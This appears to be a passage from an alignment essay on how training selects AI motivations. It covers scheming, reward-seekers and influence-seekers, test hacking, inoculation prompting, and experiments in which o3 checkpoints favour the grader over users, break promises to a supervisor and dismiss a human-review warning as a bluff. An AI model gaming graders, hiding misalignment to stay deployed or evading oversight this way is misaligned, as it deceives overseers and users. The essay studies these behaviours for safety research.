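Developers also test models before they deploy them. In an *honest test*, they give a model real control over its reward in an isolated setting and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, if it believes the offer. One that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting could get it withdrawn. The numbers in this example are invented:

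| Motivation | Before training | Relative fitness | After training | Chance of passing the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended | 90% | 0.2 | 64% | 1 | 82% |
| reward-seeker | 4% | 1 | 14% | 0.1 | 2% |
| schemer | 1% | 1 | 4% | 1 | 5% |
| kludge | 5% | 1 | 18% | 0.5 | 11% |

The test makes the intended motivation more likely, but also makes scheming slightly more likely. Redwood Research has a related worry about fitness-seekers. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may replace a reward-seeker with an *influence-seeker*, which gives up reward when that helps it stay in use.

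Another kind of reward-seeker cares only about the return that follows its current action. When training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, this kind behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. The difference would matter if the model had a chance to seize control of its reward, since doing so usually takes more than one action.

### The end node as a selection variable

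The node "I have influence through deployment" closely resembles a selection variable. It depends on behaviour, and anyone who studies a deployed model sees only patterns that gained influence. The selection is soft because influence comes in degrees. The node is also a collider, so among models that earned high reward, evidence that a model doesn't care about the task raises the probability that the model cares about reward.

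But unlike a survey's selection variable, which has no effect on the people in the survey, the end node determines which patterns control a deployed model, and so what happens next. A capable model may know this and choose its actions accordingly. A schemer's behaviour has to pass the selection filter, and being selected is also a goal the schemer already has when it acts.

A kludge of habits is most like the driver who reached the market by following a card. Fitness-seekers and schemers are like the driver with the map, except that they may have different goals that produce the same behaviour only during training. The formula for $P(m\mid\text{selected})$ applies to all of them, so knowing that training selected a behaviour doesn't tell us which kind of agent we have.

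Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own goals and revises them, and they say reflection might be the main influence on its motivations. Redwood Research expects that if a fitness-seeker cares even slightly about the long term, that concern could come to dominate its motivations on reflection, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that desire.

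The graphical model also assumes that the order of training doesn't matter much. If an agent is penalised for a crude hack early on, it may never try a subtler one that would have earned more reward. Each update then depends on the behaviour left by earlier updates, which a single graph of one episode can't represent.

### Helpful, or pretending to be

The same ambiguity arises if fine-tuning works by conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback turns a language model into a conditioned version of itself, which still predicts text but under some added assumption. Rewarding helpful answers might produce the assumption that the writer is a very helpful AI or that it is an AI pretending to be helpful, and both are consistent with high reward.

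Suppose the starting model treats the helpful AI as 99 times as likely as the pretender. If both earn full reward on every answer, the odds stay at 99 to 1 however long training goes on. But suppose the raters err slightly in the pretender's favour, approving 95% of its answers and 90% of the helpful AI's. Conditioning on 100 approved answers then multiplies the pretender's odds by about 220, making it more than twice as likely as the helpful AI.

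This calculation assumes that the model's character stays fixed throughout training, and it treats training as exact conditioning, which it isn't. It is also only about which writer the model imitates. A model that imitates a pretender may not have the pretender's motivations, though this may not matter much to someone who relies on what the model does.

### Learning the wrong goal in games

The early experiments used small agents in video games. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then moved it to random places for the test. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

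Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, the test needs a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference might only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

Other games separated different features:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
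| reward for reaching a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, leaving out unclear cases) |
| reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

These results are evidence against inferring that an agent trained on reward will pursue whatever earned the reward. They fit Turner's claim that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. The keys are an especially good example because they were useful in training only for opening chests.

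More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. This remedy requires engineers to know which features to separate, and it doesn't work for a model that understands its training, because such a model can earn full reward by seeking reward itself, however varied the levels are.

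Langosco and colleagues define what it means for an agent to pursue the wrong goal. They compare how well its test runs are explained by a mixture of fixed policies and by a mixture of agents with different reward functions, for which they suggest the maximum-entropy model. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward but the reward functions explain its behaviour better than the fixed policies do. This comparison identifies an objective that the agent acts as if it were pursuing. It doesn't show that the CoinRun agent represents the end of the level as something to reach. These agents also had no knowledge of their training that they could have used to seek reward.

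### Hacking that spreads, and prompts that permit it

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that training a language model to hack its tests also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. Alternatively, hacking may be evidence of a bad character, and training may strengthen that character's other traits too. However, Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that pursued hacks in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation, which looks more like a patchwork of motives than a single goal.

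Inoculation prompting provides evidence about the role of character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of unwanted behaviour but add an instruction that asks for it, such as to write code that works only on the given test. They do this to stop the model from learning to behave this way when nobody asks, and they leave the instruction out at test time. They expect an instruction to work better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training.

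Bayes' rule suggests why this might work. Suppose the starting model is a mixture of an honest character and a cheat, and training keeps only the runs with a hack:

| Character | Share before training | Hacks unasked | Share of kept runs | Hacks when told to | Share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest and obedient | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| cheat | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 10% |

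Without an instruction to hack, a hack almost always comes from a cheating character, so training on hacks makes the model more of a cheat. An obedient character would also hack if instructed to, so in that case the hack isn't evidence of which character produced it. Because the rewarded output is the same in both cases, the reward alone can't determine what the model learns.

On this account, inoculation leaves the cheat in place without strengthening it. That fits the results of another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025). Its inoculated models rarely showed the unwanted trait by default, but a prompt as simple as "You are evil" brought it out, and sometimes even a prompt about writing secure code did. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Riché and Warncke attribute some of it to having any fixed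 prompt in training, which would let a model learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present.

The same paper notes that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models. It also cites a 2026 finding by Wong and colleagues that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Reward against character

If priors matter as much as the behavioural selection model implies, developers might be able to give a model a good character before reinforcement learning begins. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether such a character survives a reward that works against it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

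In one experiment, models received reward for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60% by then, and roughly matched the original model after 120 steps. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but these models still reached 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay didn't come specifically from that rule.

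In the other experiment, they trained models on coding tasks that could be hacked. The original model's hacking rate on one set of new, impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with character training also learned to hack. But the character-trained models still hacked less than the original model on text tasks unlike the ones in training.

We would expect this if selection mostly determines what a model does in rewarded situations, while its earlier training has more influence elsewhere. The experiment also shows that models can behave similarly but reason differently. The models with character training preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary mathematics problem.

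### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that wants to satisfy its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate them by changing what a model believes about the grader:

1. They generate thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
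2. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses a given style.

The reversal is essential. In earlier trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models guessed that everyone else shared it. Let $p$ be how often a model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $q$ how often it does so when the beliefs are reversed. The measure is the difference in log odds:

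$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

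They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the growing effect was specific to the grader.

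A further test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Without any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the difference came from it becoming more honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

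The method also detected models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks, so these models had probably learned something more general than specific hacks.

This is the best evidence so far against the view that models learn only fixed habits. A habit of writing code in one style wouldn't reverse when a model read that the grader preferred another. The result is also evidence for Christiano's prediction that training favours policies directed at reward in models that understand what a grader is. It doesn't meet Turner's test, since the models produced what the grader preferred without interfering with the reward signal. But the evidence comes mostly from short coding tasks and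 a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to hack from those that are harder. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A representation that affects behaviour is closer to a motivation than an as-if objective is, although a model could also use it to pursue some other goal.

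### For its own sake, or for something else

None of these tests distinguishes a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid retraining or gain influence later. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives a small example of this difficulty. The user asks for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that another kind would score higher. o3 followed the hint more often late in its capabilities training than earlier in the run, even decoding a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-follow programming language. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint anyway.

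The transcripts from that experiment are consistent with both a reward-seeker and a schemer. In the discussion, one researcher argued that only something close to a reward-seeker would use such an obvious hack, because a schemer would avoid revealing its misalignment and risking retraining. The reply was that a schemer might reasonably expect not to be retrained, since developers rarely carry out expensive retraining over a toy problem. A model that began seeking reward as a means to another goal might also continue out of habit, without considering its original reason.

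It is also disputed whether every such model adapts to its grader. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic complains that Claude Opus keeps trying to look successful even after agreeing that the user dislikes this. The critic thinks Opus is acting on "an overpowering urge", because a model trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, should stop at that point. In reply, a defender of the reward-seeking account cites the experiments with contrasting documents and calls OpenAI's models the clearest case. Both could be right about different models. Running those experiments on the models that seem to act on urges would help settle the question, because an urge should stay the same when a model's beliefs about the grader change.
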